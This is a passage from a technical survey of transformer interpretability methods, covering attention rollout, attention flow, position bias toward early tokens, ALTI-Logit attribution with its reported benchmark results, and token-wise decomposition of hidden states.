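$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12&0\\ \tfrac13&\tfrac13&\tfrac13\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\ \tfrac34&\tfrac14&0\\ \tfrac{11}{18}&\tfrac{5}{18}&\tfrac{2}{18}\end{pmatrix}.$$

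In one layer, the last token draws equally on all three tokens. After two layers, 11/18 of its weight is on the first token, although neither layer gives that token more weight than the others. In the second layer, the last token takes a third of its vector from each position. The first token already makes up all of the vector at position 1, half at position 2 and a third at position 3, while the last token's content is present only at position 3.

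Giving the residual connection half the weight in each layer changes the result:

$$R=\tfrac12(I+A)=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\ \tfrac14&\tfrac34&0\\ \tfrac16&\tfrac16&\tfrac46\end{pmatrix},\qquad R^2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\ \tfrac7{16}&\tfrac9{16}&0\\ \tfrac{23}{72}&\tfrac{17}{72}&\tfrac{32}{72}\end{pmatrix}.$$

Now the last token has the most weight and the middle token the least, so the weights form a U. The U disappears as more layers are added. After four such layers, the weights from first token to last are about 56%, 24% and 20%, and with more layers the first token's share approaches 100%.

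### Attention weights as capacities

Rollout treats an attention weight as the proportion of information that passes along a connection, whereas attention flow treats it as the most that can pass. A route with weights of 1/2 and 1/3 therefore counts as 1/6 in rollout but can carry up to 1/3 in attention flow. In attention flow, a token's score is the largest total flow that can travel from it to the output without exceeding the limit on any connection.

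In *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022), Metzger, Siber and colleagues adapt attention flow to decoders. Connections in their network run only from a token to itself and to later tokens, and the output is the top-layer vector at the last position. They calculate the flow for each input token separately, so the tokens don't compete for capacity. In the three-token example without the residual, the flows are 1, 2/3 and 1/3. The first token has 50% of the total, compared with 61% in rollout.

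To correct for position, Metzger and colleagues require that all input tokens have the same score if every connection has the same capacity. In a network with equal capacities and at least two layers, a token's flow is proportional to the number of positions from that token to the output position, counting both. Dividing by this number would meet the requirement, but the published divisor is $1+(O-(n-m))-m$, where $m$ is the source token, $n$ is the predicted token and $O$ is the number of tokens in the sequence. Because $m$ cancels out, the formula as printed divides every token's flow by the same number and leaves the tokens' ranking unchanged.

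This may be one reason Metzger and colleagues still found that the first token contributed most in GPT-2 and in DialoGPT, a conversational model, whatever the input. They suggested that DialoGPT might have learned this from Reddit, where many comments are very short. Attention sinks are another likely cause.

Dividing by the number of positions gives all three tokens in the example a score of 1/3. With half the weight on the residual, it gives 1/6, 1/6 and 4/6, which are the weights after a single layer. The correction therefore removes everything the second layer added. This is appropriate only if the extra routes from early tokens carry no real influence. If GPT-2 uses a late pronoun to retrieve what an earlier name revealed about gender, the correction discards part of what the researcher wants to measure.

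### Why attention alone ends at the first token

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the pattern in $A^2$ holds much more generally. Their theorem covers a stack of single-head attention layers with a causal mask and no residual connections, normalization or feed-forward networks. It assumes that the query and key matrices have bounded size and that the product of the value matrices stays bounded as layers are added. Attention scores are then bounded too, so every token gives each permitted token at least some minimum weight $\epsilon$. If $P^{(t)}$ is the product of the first $t+1$ attention matrices, then for some constant $C$ below 1 and every source token $j$ after the first,

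$$P^{(t)}_{ij} \le C\,\big(1-(j-1)\epsilon\big)^t .$$

In each layer, at least a share $(j-1)\epsilon$ of the weight on position $j$ and later positions moves to positions before $j$, and the mask prevents it from moving back. The first token can attend only to itself, so weight that reaches it stays there. The weight on every other token therefore shrinks to zero with depth.

With uniform attention, nearly all the weight ends up on the first token at ordinary depths. A token at position $i$ attends equally to positions 1 through $i$, whose average is $(i+1)/2$, so each layer halves the average distance to the first token. For the last token in a text of 2,048 tokens, 24 layers reduce that distance from 2,047 positions to about 0.0001, so more than 99.98% of the weight is on the first token.

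Restricting attention to a window of recent tokens slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it. If each token can attend only to itself and the 128 tokens before it, information from the first token takes at least 16 layers to reach position 2,049, but with enough layers the first token still ends up with all the weight. Some models instead let every token attend to all of the first $K$ tokens, including those that come after it. The weight then collapses onto those $K$ tokens as a group, and each keeps a positive share.

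Position encodings, which tell attention where tokens are, can pull in the other direction. ALiBi subtracts a penalty $m$ from the attention score for each token of distance, so within one layer the weight falls exponentially with distance. But more routes lead to distant tokens. Over $t+1$ layers, there are $\binom{t+x}{x}$ routes to a token $x$ positions back, and its total weight is of the order

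$$\binom{t+x}{x}e^{-mx}.$$

This expression peaks at about $x=t/(e^m-1)$. Each extra layer moves the peak back by about 0.8 tokens when $m$ is 0.8, and by about 100 tokens when $m$ is 0.01. The true peak may be elsewhere, because the estimate omits factors that can vary with distance. Wu and colleagues found a similar trade-off for RoPE, the encoding in Llama and Qwen. RoPE rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. The result assumes the model relies on the dimensions that rotate slowly, and the decay with distance is much weaker.

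They also trained small attention-only networks to find which of eight items matched a query. Even when the match was equally likely to be anywhere in the training sequences, deeper networks favoured earlier items more strongly, with or without a position encoding. Large language models show a different pattern called "lost in the middle", in which they retrieve information better from the beginning or end of a long text than from its middle. The small networks showed this pattern only when matches were more common at both ends of the training sequences, so training data may contribute to it in large models too.

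### What the residual connection restores

Real models with dozens of layers don't ignore everything after the first token, a discrepancy that Wu and colleagues left as an open problem. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* addresses it by adding a residual connection and letting attention's share of the weight vary by layer. Under similar boundedness conditions, the weight still collapses onto the first token if the sum of attention's shares grows without limit as layers are added, which happens with any fixed share, even 1% per layer. If the sum stays finite, later tokens keep some weight.

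For a finite number of layers, Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived a formula for the last token's weights. It assumes uniform attention, as in the three-token example, with $H$ layers and a share $\alpha$ for attention in each. With $x$ for a token's position as a fraction of the text's length, the density of weight in a long text is

$$\rho(x)=(1-\alpha)^H\,\delta(1-x)+\sum_{r=1}^{H}\binom{H}{r}\alpha^r(1-\alpha)^{H-r}\,\frac{1}{(r-1)!}\Big(\ln\frac1x\Big)^{r-1}.$$

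The first term represents the route that follows the residual connection through every layer. The spike at the last token, written $\delta$, has weight $(1-\alpha)^H$.

The sum covers the routes with $r$ attention steps. The factors with $\binom{H}{r}$ give the total weight of these routes, and the rest gives its distribution over the text. One step spreads the weight evenly. With two steps, the first can lead to any position $z$ between $x$ and the end, and the second spreads evenly over everything up to $z$, with density $1/z$. Adding up the possibilities gives

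$$\int_x^1\frac{dz}{z}=\ln\frac1x,$$

which is zero at the end of the text and grows without limit toward the beginning. Each further step concentrates the weight more strongly at the beginning.

The value of $\alpha$ matters a great deal. The table applies the uniform-attention model to 24 layers and a text of 2,048 tokens.

| Attention's share in each layer | Weight from the residual route alone | Average source position |
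|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.000006% | 3 |
| 5% | 29% | 1,116 |

With a 50% residual share, the last token gets about as much weight through the residual route as a single token in the middle of the text. The traditional equal split between attention and the residual therefore does almost nothing to prevent collapse at this depth. This helps explain why it barely improved on attention alone when researchers compared both with measured influence.

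Chowdhury describes a "dead zone" in the middle of the text where influence is of order $1/(H-1)!$, or about $4\times10^{-23}$ for 24 layers. That is the coefficient's size for routes that use attention in every layer. Routes that use attention in only one layer add $H\alpha(1-\alpha)^{H-1}$ at every position. With $\alpha$ at 5%, they add 0.37, on a scale where 1 is an even spread of influence over the whole text. The middle has less influence than the ends, but its influence is far from negligible.

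### Tests on untrained and trained models

The formula is exact only for a simplified model that omits normalization, feed-forward networks and the effect of changing a token on the attention weights. The last omission matters little before training, because random queries and keys produce scores near zero, which makes attention almost uniform.

Chowdhury tested the formula on Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model, using random weights and texts of 2,048 tokens. The test measured each input token's influence by the length of its gradient, which indicates how strongly a small change to that token would affect the output. The measured profile had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the formula, and removing RoPE hardly changed it. Untrained GPT-2 models with 12 and 24 layers also produced U-shaped profiles.

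The pretrained Qwen2-0.5B still showed the U in an average over 200 texts, and the ratio of the curve's highest point to its lowest had grown from about 100 to about 1,000. The peak at the end had spread over the last 10–15% of the text. New peaks had appeared where Chowdhury joined excerpts from different documents, so the model had learned to respond to changes in content.

The result for the trained model is weaker evidence because it uses the gradient of the sum of all logits. Adding the same amount to every logit changes this sum but not the probabilities, so a token could strongly influence the sum without affecting the prediction. In a random network, other combinations of logits should have much the same profile, but training can make the profiles differ.

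*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* provides better evidence, because its main measure is the gradient of the predicted token's probability. It covers ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. Their influence profiles were broad and often U-shaped, and none collapsed onto the first token. Zeroing one token's embedding at a time and recording the change in the predicted token's logit gave similar profiles.

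### A property of the model or an artefact of the method?

Rollout multiplies matrices with no negative entries, so every additional route can only increase a token's weight. In the model itself, each route carries a vector, and vectors can cancel. Suppose that in the three-token example with the residual, the second layer's value and output matrices reverse the sign of every vector. The two routes from the first token that use attention only once then cancel exactly, and the last token's weights become

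$$\tfrac14\,(I-A)(I+A)=\tfrac14\,(I-A^2)\quad\Rightarrow\quad \Big(-\tfrac{11}{72},\ -\tfrac{5}{72},\ \tfrac{16}{72}\Big).$$

Rollout would still give the first token 23/72, more than twice the size of its actual contribution. But the middle token remains the lowest, and the first token's share of the total absolute contribution rises slightly, from 32% to 34%. Cancellation can make rollout's estimate of a contribution's size badly wrong without removing the advantage of early tokens.

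Attention sinks are a more serious problem for rollout based on attention weights. If every later token gives 65% of its attention to the first one, two layers of attention-only rollout leave 12% of the weight for all other tokens, even if the first token's value vectors are close to zero and add almost nothing. Liang and colleagues found that rollout maps with the residual included concentrated on a few unimportant tokens in this way. The same thing happened in BERT and two other encoders, so the causal mask can't be the only cause.

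The early-token advantage also appears when influence is measured with gradients or by removing embeddings, instead of by multiplying attention matrices. These methods use the full model, including its feed-forward networks and any cancellation between routes. Collapse onto the first token therefore looks like an artefact of giving attention too much weight, but a more moderate early advantage seems to be real, at least on average.

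The untrained models support this conclusion. In Chowdhury's simplified model, all routes that use attention in the same layers pass through the same value and output matrices. These routes differ only in their attention weights, which are positive, so the routes can't cancel one another. Routes that use attention in different layers pass through different random matrices, and their vectors are nearly at right angles. The early advantage before training therefore doesn't depend on ignoring direction.

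Rollout can also predict some effects of changing a trained model. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* multiplied attention's output by 0.8 or 1.2 in every layer of six models and used rollout to predict whether the first 26 and last 26 of 256 tokens would gain or lose influence. All 24 predictions had the right direction, although four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero. The predicted changes were usually too large. When attention was weakened in BLOOM-7B, the predicted increase in the last 26 tokens' share of influence was 8.4 percentage points, but the measured increase was 2.3.

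This version of rollout takes some account of direction. If $x$ is the residual and $a$ is attention's output, attention's share of the weight in a layer is

$$\lambda=\frac{\|x+a\|+\|a\|-\|x\|}{2\,\|x+a\|}.$$

For a residual of length 10 and an attention output of length 2, attention's share is 17% if they point the same way, 11% if they are at right angles and zero if they are opposed. A plain ratio of lengths, $\|a\|/(\|x\|+\|a\|)$, gives 17% in all three cases. Using it increased the average distance from measured influence from 0.10 to 0.24 across the ten models, and from 0.11 to 0.36 in the five that use RoPE. Ignoring direction can therefore distort the profile considerably when doing so affects the balance between attention and the residual.

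Chowdhury considers it partly circular to attribute the resulting U to the architecture, because the mixing shares come from trained models. For the five models with ALiBi, however, the mixing shares were the only information from training that the rollout used. It replaced the learned attention patterns with ones that depend only on distance and still came close to the measured profiles.

A causal mask and a residual connection don't guarantee a U. The same study gives a three-token counterexample in which the last token pays 98% of its attention to the middle one, and the middle one pays 99% to itself. When many small steps add up to a total attention share of 2, the middle token receives 84% of the weight. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, reach the same conclusion for gradients. They split the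 gradient at each position into parts that arrive through the residual connection, through attention from later positions and through processing at the position itself. The squared length of a sum of two parts is

$$\|a+b\|^2=\|a\|^2+\|b\|^2+2\,a\cdot b,$$

and the last term can be negative, so the separate lengths don't determine the profile. Huan and Yuan prove that a U appears when the parts satisfy certain limits on their sizes and correlations. They also show that the residual connection can preserve an advantage for late tokens but doesn't create one. When a model predicts from its last position, that advantage is present from the start, because the whole gradient begins there.

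Even a correct influence profile doesn't show that a model uses the content of early tokens well. Removing an attention sink can disturb a model's predictions even though the sink carries little content, so some of the first token's measured influence may come from its role as a sink. The profiles for the ten models are also averages over about 1,000 texts each, so they hide the differences between texts that determine which words matter for a particular prediction.

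## ALTI-Logit: tracing contributions to the output logits

A decoder scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token, and the length of a contribution vector does not show which tokens it favours. A long vector from the word "dog" could raise the score of "barking", lower it or leave it unchanged. Ferrando and colleagues therefore measured contributions in logits. Their method, ALTI-Logit, splits a candidate word's logit into terms from each layer and position, then uses a form of rollout to divide those terms among the input tokens.

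### From lengths to logits

Each token $w$ in the vocabulary has an output vector $U_w$, and its logit is the dot product of $U_w$ with the final vector at the last position. Suppose the output vector of "has" is (1, 0), and two earlier tokens contribute (0, 10) and (2, 0) to the final vector. The first contribution is five times as long as the second but adds nothing to the logit of "has", while the second adds 2. A contribution of (−2, 0) would have the same length as the second but subtract 2.

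Components in a pre-LN model only add to the residual stream, so the final vector is a sum. Let $T$ be the last position, $x^0_T$ its embedding, $a^l_T$ the output of attention in layer $l$ without the residual, and $o^l_T$ the output of the feed-forward network. Then

$$\mathrm{logit}_w = x^L_T\cdot U_w = x^0_T\cdot U_w+\sum_{l=1}^{L} a^l_T\cdot U_w+\sum_{l=1}^{L} o^l_T\cdot U_w .$$

The residual connection has no term of its own because it only carries forward what earlier components have written. The pre-LN formula for attention then splits each attention term by source position:

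$$a^l_T\cdot U_w=\sum_{j\le T}\Delta^l_j+b^l_O\cdot U_w,\qquad \Delta^l_j=\Big(\sum_h \alpha^{l,h}_{T,j}\big(n^l_jW^{l,h}_VW^{l,h}_O+\theta^{l,h}\big)\Big)\cdot U_w .$$

$\Delta^l_j$ is the number of logits that layer $l$ adds to or subtracts from word $w$ by reading position $j$.

These equations leave out the normalization that GPT-2 applies just before it computes the logits. As in BERT, all the terms share one divisor, so dividing by it doesn't change their signs or order. Subtracting the means and applying the learned scale is equivalent to using a slightly different output vector for each word.

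Ferrando and colleagues compared vector lengths and logits directly in a translation experiment. They trained a six-layer German–English model and tested it on 508 sentence pairs in which people had marked the corresponding words. They used the contributions of the German words to link each English word to its source. The error rate was 48.6% with attention weights, 41.4% with vector lengths and 26.0% with contributions to the English word's logit. Unlike the length method, the logit method has the advantage of using the English word itself.

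### Shares of a mixed vector

Adding up $\Delta^l_j$ over the layers gives a total for each position, which Ferrando and colleagues call the Logit explanation. This total would be the contribution of token $j$ if the vector at position $j$ contained only that token, but after a few layers the vector also contains content from earlier tokens.

ALTI estimates how much of each vector comes from which token. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, developed it for encoders. It starts from the same parts of the attention block as the context-mixing ratio, so a token's own part includes the residual. But it measures how close each part is to the whole output instead of how long the part is. With $y_i$ for the block's output at position $i$ and $t_{ij}$ for the part from token $j$, the share is

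$$c_{ij}=\frac{\max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1-\|y_i-t_{ij}\|_1\big)}{\sum_k\max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1-\|y_i-t_{ik}\|_1\big)},$$

where the L1 length $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries.

For example, the parts (5, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 1) add up to (3, 1), which has an L1 length of 4.

| Part | L1 distance from (3, 1) | Closeness | ALTI share | Share by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
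| (5, 0) | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| (−2, 0) | 6 | −2, raised to 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The part that subtracts gets a share of zero, but it still affects the other shares. Without it, the sum would be (5, 1) and the other two parts would have shares of 5/6 and 1/6. The longest part's share is also reduced because its first entry, 5, is larger than the sum's first entry, 3.

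The 2022 study gives two reasons for preferring closeness over length. The parts point in very different directions, especially in early layers, so their lengths alone miss much of how they combine. A few outlier dimensions can also dominate Euclidean length. In the feed-forward outlier example, eight large entries made up about 90% of the squared length but only 24% of the L1 length.

In BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, deleting the tokens with the highest ALTI scores changed predictions more than deleting those chosen by gradient-based methods. This supports ALTI only for encoders, which have no causal mask favouring the first tokens.

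To apply ALTI to logits, let $C^l$ be the matrix of shares in layer $l$. The product $M^{l-1}=C^{l-1}\cdots C^1$ estimates how much of each input token is in each vector that enters layer $l$. ALTI-Logit divides every logit term in these proportions, so the score of input token $s$ is

$$\Delta_{w\leftarrow s}=\sum_{l}\sum_{j\le T}\Delta^l_j\,M^{l-1}_{j,s}.$$

Ferrando and colleagues illustrate this with the prediction of "time" after "Once upon a". Suppose that in one layer the second position adds 10 logits and the third adds 4. If "upon" makes up half of the vector at the second position and a quarter of the vector at the third, its score from that layer is

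$$10\cdot\tfrac12+4\cdot\tfrac14=6\ \text{logits}.$$

The shares at each position add up to one, so this step redistributes the logits among the tokens without changing their total. Replacing $M$ with the identity matrix gives the Logit explanation again.

### Comparing two candidate words

A single logit is hard to interpret because it combines many kinds of evidence and because only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. For example, after "Can you stop the dog from", the word "from" favours any verb ending in "-ing", so it can dominate an explanation of the logit for "barking" even though it doesn't help distinguish "barking" from "walking".

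Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, proposed explaining why a model prefers one word to another. In their example, "dog" favours "barking" over "crying", while "stop" favours "barking" over "walking". For ALTI-Logit, the contrastive score is the difference between a token's scores for the two words:

$$\Delta_{(w-f)\leftarrow s}=\Delta_{w\leftarrow s}-\Delta_{f\leftarrow s}.$$

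This is the same as using $U_w-U_f$ as the output vector. A token that adds 3 to both words' logits scores zero, and a token with a negative score contributes more to the logit of the alternative $f$ than to that of $w$. The difference between the two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the words' probabilities, so increasing the difference by 1 multiplies the odds of $w$ over $f$ by about 2.7.

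Yin and Neubig applied the idea to gradients and to erasure, which removes a token from the input and measures how the output changes. They tested the methods on GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion parameters. The contrastive versions agreed better with grammatical evidence overall, while the ordinary versions did not always beat random scores. The contrastive versions' advantage was usually larger when the evidence was further from the predicted word.

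### The grammar tests of 2023

Ferrando and colleagues tested their method on three sizes of GPT-2 (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters), OPT (125 million), and two sizes of BLOOM (560 million and 1.1 billion). They used sentences in which a grammatical rule identifies the word that should determine the prediction.

Nine of the datasets came from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ by one word, with only one sentence in each pair being grammatical. In "A report about the Impressionists has", for example, "report" requires "has" rather than "have". Four more datasets also tested subject-verb agreement, using longer sentences from Wikipedia with nouns of the opposite number as distractions.

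The last dataset was for indirect object identification, a task from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The first clause introduces two people, the second repeats one of them as the giver, and the model has to name the receiver. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the answer is "Mary". GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples, with an average gap of 3.56 logits. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) notes that the task remains a common benchmark for methods that assign credit to parts of a model.

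The score was mean reciprocal rank. For each sentence, the researchers ranked the tokens by their contrastive scores and took one divided by the rank of the first token that counted as evidence. If that token comes first in half the sentences and second in the rest, the average is 0.75. The table shows selected results for GPT-2 Small and includes random rankings because they can score quite well on short sentences.

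| What the model must choose | Distance to evidence, in tokens | Erasure | Gradient norm | Logit | ALTI-Logit | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun right after "this" or "these" | 1 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| The same, with an adjective in between | 2.1 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| "Themselves" or "herself" | 3.2 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| "Also" or "ever" after "Even" | 3.2 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
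| Verb after a distracting noun | 3.9 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Verb in the longest Wikipedia sentences | 16.4 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Indirect object | 14.9 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The two logit methods did better on average than the gradient and erasure methods, but both scored below random on the sentences that begin with "Even". Tracing the logits back with ALTI made little difference to the average over the nine BLiMP sets, which was 0.74 with ALTI and 0.73 without it in GPT-2 Small, and 0.70 with ALTI and 0.72 without it in GPT-2 XL.

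Ferrando and colleagues point out that ALTI helped most when the evidence was further away. It improved scores on all four Wikipedia sets in both models and reduced them for nouns that closely follow "this" or "these". However, the gain in GPT-2 Small was no larger when the evidence was 16 tokens away than when it was three tokens away.

Rollout's preference for early tokens may explain part of this pattern. The subject of a sentence often comes near the beginning, as does the name that "herself" refers to, so a method that moves credit toward early tokens will tend to find them. When the evidence is "this" near the end, such a method moves credit away from it. The loss should then be greater in deeper models, as it was with an adjective in between. ALTI lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.81 in the 12-layer GPT-2 Small and from 0.93 to 0.62 in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. A baseline that ranked tokens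 from first to last would have shown how much of the gain came from position.

### A correction, and newer models

The Wikipedia scores are too low because many of the labels were wrong. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) found in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the 2023 study had used the first subject in each sentence as the evidence, even when the verb belonged to a later subject. They built a new dataset of 29,000 examples and analyzed only those the model got right. ALTI-Logit scored 0.81 for GPT-2 Small, compared with about 0.60 in the earlier study.

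The correction is also evidence that ALTI-Logit does more than favour early tokens. If it succeeded only by favouring them, labels that always marked the first subject should have raised its score, but they seem to have lowered it.

Arras and colleagues then adapted ALTI-Logit to Llama 3 and compared it with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP distributes the logit backward through every layer, including the feed-forward networks. AttnLRP, a newer version, also credits inputs for their effect on the attention weights, which ALTI-Logit and LRP treat as fixed. The table gives mean reciprocal ranks on the corrected dataset.

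| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

ALTI-Logit's lead in 2023 therefore doesn't extend to these newer models, and Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal. The marker at the beginning of the text, typically an attention sink, may be part of the reason, because ALTI-Logit gave it a high score in the Llama examples they plotted. But the marker can't explain the whole gap. If it only pushed the subject from first place to second, the subject would still be among the top two tokens. In Llama-3.2-1B, ALTI-Logit ranked the subject in the top two in 69% of sentences, compared with 88% for AttnLRP.

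### Layers and name-mover heads

Because ALTI-Logit scores each layer separately, it can also indicate where in the model a word affects the prediction. Ferrando and colleagues found that the layers whose scores agreed best with the grammatical evidence also tended to change the logit difference most. In GPT-2 XL, for verbs that follow a distracting noun, both the agreement and the change in logit difference peaked around layers 28, 35 and 40 of 48. For the Wikipedia sentences and the indirect object task, both rose toward the last layers, which suggests that the model makes these predictions after it has collected enough context.

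The evidence tended to contribute less in sentences that GPT-2 XL got wrong than in those it got right. Some difference is unavoidable, because an error means that the terms add up to a negative logit difference.

The indirect object task allows a comparison with experiments that changed the model's internal state. Wang and colleagues took one attention head of GPT-2 Small at a time and replaced its direct effect on the logits with its effect in a text with other names. Three heads in layers 10 and 11 strongly favoured the right name. These name-mover heads attend to a name and copy it to the output. Two heads in layers 11 and 12 attend to names in the same way but lower their logits. Wang and colleagues speculated that these negative heads keep the model from being too confident.

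Ferrando and colleagues found the same behaviour without changing the model. In an example where Yvette gives a banana to Angie, the three name-mover heads read the position of "Angie" and raised its logit relative to "Yvette", while the two negative heads lowered it. This agreement supports the logit terms for individual heads, but it is weaker evidence than an independent discovery because the researchers already knew which heads to look at.

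A large logit term doesn't mean that the prediction depends on the head. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name-mover heads together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated.

### Where the credit can go wrong

ALTI-Logit ranked the receiver's name first in every indirect object example, but its explanation omits part of what the task requires. GPT-2 has to detect that "John" occurs twice to choose "Mary". Wang and colleagues found that the second "John" affects the output mainly by changing where the name-mover heads attend, as part of a larger circuit. ALTI-Logit treats the attention weights as fixed, so it doesn't attribute this effect to "John". The test can't detect the omission because it counts only "Mary" as evidence.

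An explanation can agree with linguistic evidence without being faithful to the model, because a grammatical rule identifies the word that should matter, but the model can reach the right answer from another word. Ferrando and colleagues left out two BLiMP sets for this reason. In "Many people have", for example, the model could use either "many" or "people" to choose the plural verb.

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) looked for a connection between the two properties in three decoders, including GPT-2. It compared the words an explanation selected with the words people had marked as reasons for the answer, and tested whether keeping the selected words preserved the prediction better than keeping random ones. The two results were practically uncorrelated in all three models, with absolute correlations below 0.04. The study did not test ALTI-Logit, and with about 400 examples per model,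 it could have missed a weak relationship. Human judgments about the meaning of a text are also less precise than a rule of grammar. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat the 2023 scores as a measure of faithfulness, which requires separate tests that remove tokens from the input.

Another problem is that ALTI-Logit doesn't assign the feed-forward terms to any token in the text. Ferrando and colleagues found a feed-forward unit in GPT-2 Small that favours singular nouns after "this" or "that", and another that favours plural nouns after "these" or "those". After "William described this", the first unit raises the logit of "movie" relative to "movies". The word "this" causes the increase, but none of it counts toward that word's score. The token scores therefore add up only to attention's part of the logit difference. If "this" adds 1 logit to the difference through attention and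 3 through feed-forward networks, its score is only 1.

Splitting the feed-forward networks with integrated gradients could in principle fill this gap, since multiplying each token's part by the output vector would give its contribution in logits. But it isn't clear that this would improve agreement with grammar, because LRP also traces credit through the feed-forward networks and scored lower than ALTI-Logit on both GPT-2 models.

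A more basic problem is that ALTI-Logit uses positive shares to divide logit contributions that can be positive or negative. Suppose the vector at one position is (2, 2), the sum of (2, 0) from token A and (0, 2) from token B. ALTI gives each token a share of one half. Suppose also that a later attention layer reads this position so that each unit in the first direction adds 5 to a word's logit and each unit in the second subtracts 1. The position then contributes 8 logits, and ALTI-Logit assigns 4 to each token. Tracing the two parts separately gives +10 for A and −2 for B. ALTI-Logit gets the total right but shows B as raising the word's logit when B actually lowers it.

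Shares can also be misleading when a later component removes what an earlier one wrote. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in a four-layer model similar to GPT-2, where six of the eight heads in the third layer together removed about 90% of what one head in the first layer had written. The first-layer head appeared to favour the predicted word in four prompts chosen for the purpose, such as "bottom" after a sentence about a cupboard. When the researchers gave the head unrelated text as input, its apparent contribution hardly changed, so it was not using the prompt to choose the word.

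When one head adds to a logit and a later head removes the addition, ALTI-Logit can assign the two changes to different tokens, whereas in a plain sum of logit terms they would largely cancel. Suppose a head reads token A and adds 5 to the logit, and a later head reads the last position and subtracts 5. If ALTI estimates that the vector at the last position is 20% token A and 80% the last token, ALTI-Logit assigns A only −1 of the later head's −5. A ends up with +4 and the last token with −4, although the two heads' combined effect on the logit is zero.

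## Splitting the final hidden state by input token in OPT

ALTI-Logit can attribute a prediction to the wrong tokens because, between layers, it reduces each token's part of a vector to a positive share. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) keeps these parts as vectors through to the output. It splits the final hidden state, the vector from which a decoder predicts the next token, into one vector for each input token and one for the model's biases. In the earlier example of tokens A and B, this recovers B's negative contribution, which ALTI-Logit missed.

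### One vector per token

Let $x^l_{i\leftarrow k}$ be the part of the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ that comes from input token $k$, and let $b^l_i$ be the bias vector. At every layer,

$$x^l_i=\sum_{k\le i}x^l_{i\leftarrow k}+b^l_i .$$

At the start, each position contains only its own token's embedding, including the position code. All other parts and the bias vector are zero. Each component of the model then updates every part separately.

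Normalization divides each part by the standard deviation of the complete vector, as in the BERT formula:

$$n_{i\leftarrow k}=\frac{x^{l-1}_{i\leftarrow k}-m(x^{l-1}_{i\leftarrow k})}{s(x^{l-1}_i)}\odot\gamma .$$

Attention collects token $k$'s parts from every position that may contain them:

$$a_{i\leftarrow k}=\sum_{j=k}^{i}\sum_h\alpha^{h}_{i,j}\,n_{j\leftarrow k}W^{h}_VW^{h}_O .$$

The formulas for a single attention block attribute everything taken from position $j$ to token $j$. In the split by input token, if the vector for "actor" already contains a part from "Ron", that part still counts as a contribution from "Ron" when a later position attends to "actor".

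The residual connection adds $x^{l-1}_{i\leftarrow k}$ to $a_{i\leftarrow k}$. The parts then pass through a second normalization and the feed-forward network, and another residual addition gives $x^l_{i\leftarrow k}$. After the last layer, the final normalization and the output matrix turn each part into logits:

$$z_i=\sum_{k\le i}z_{i\leftarrow k}+z_{i\leftarrow\mathrm{bias}} .$$

The bias vector goes through the same steps, and each component adds its learned offsets and biases to it. The vector still varies with the text because the attention weights and standard deviations applied to it depend on the text.

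Keeping the parts separate takes a lot of memory. For a text of 2,048 tokens, a model normally has 2,048 vectors in each layer, but the decomposition needs about 2.1 million.

### Replacing the activation function with its tangent

Only the activation function in the feed-forward network prevents a direct split. Oh and Schuler replace it, at each hidden unit, with its tangent line at the unit's actual input $u$:

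$$\sigma(u)=\sigma'(u)\,u+\big(\sigma(u)-\sigma'(u)\,u\big).$$

The slope $\sigma'(u)$ multiplies each token's part of $u$, and the intercept in brackets goes to the bias vector.

Another option is a line through the origin with slope $\sigma(u)/u$, which needs no intercept. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) uses this proportional split for BERT and RoBERTa. For a single activation function, it gives the same parts as integrated gradients. The table compares the two splits for a GELU unit that receives 3 from one token and −2 from another.

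| Split | First token | Second token | Intercept | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent | 3.250 | −2.167 | −0.242 | 0.841 |
| Proportional | 2.524 | −1.683 | 0 | 0.841 |

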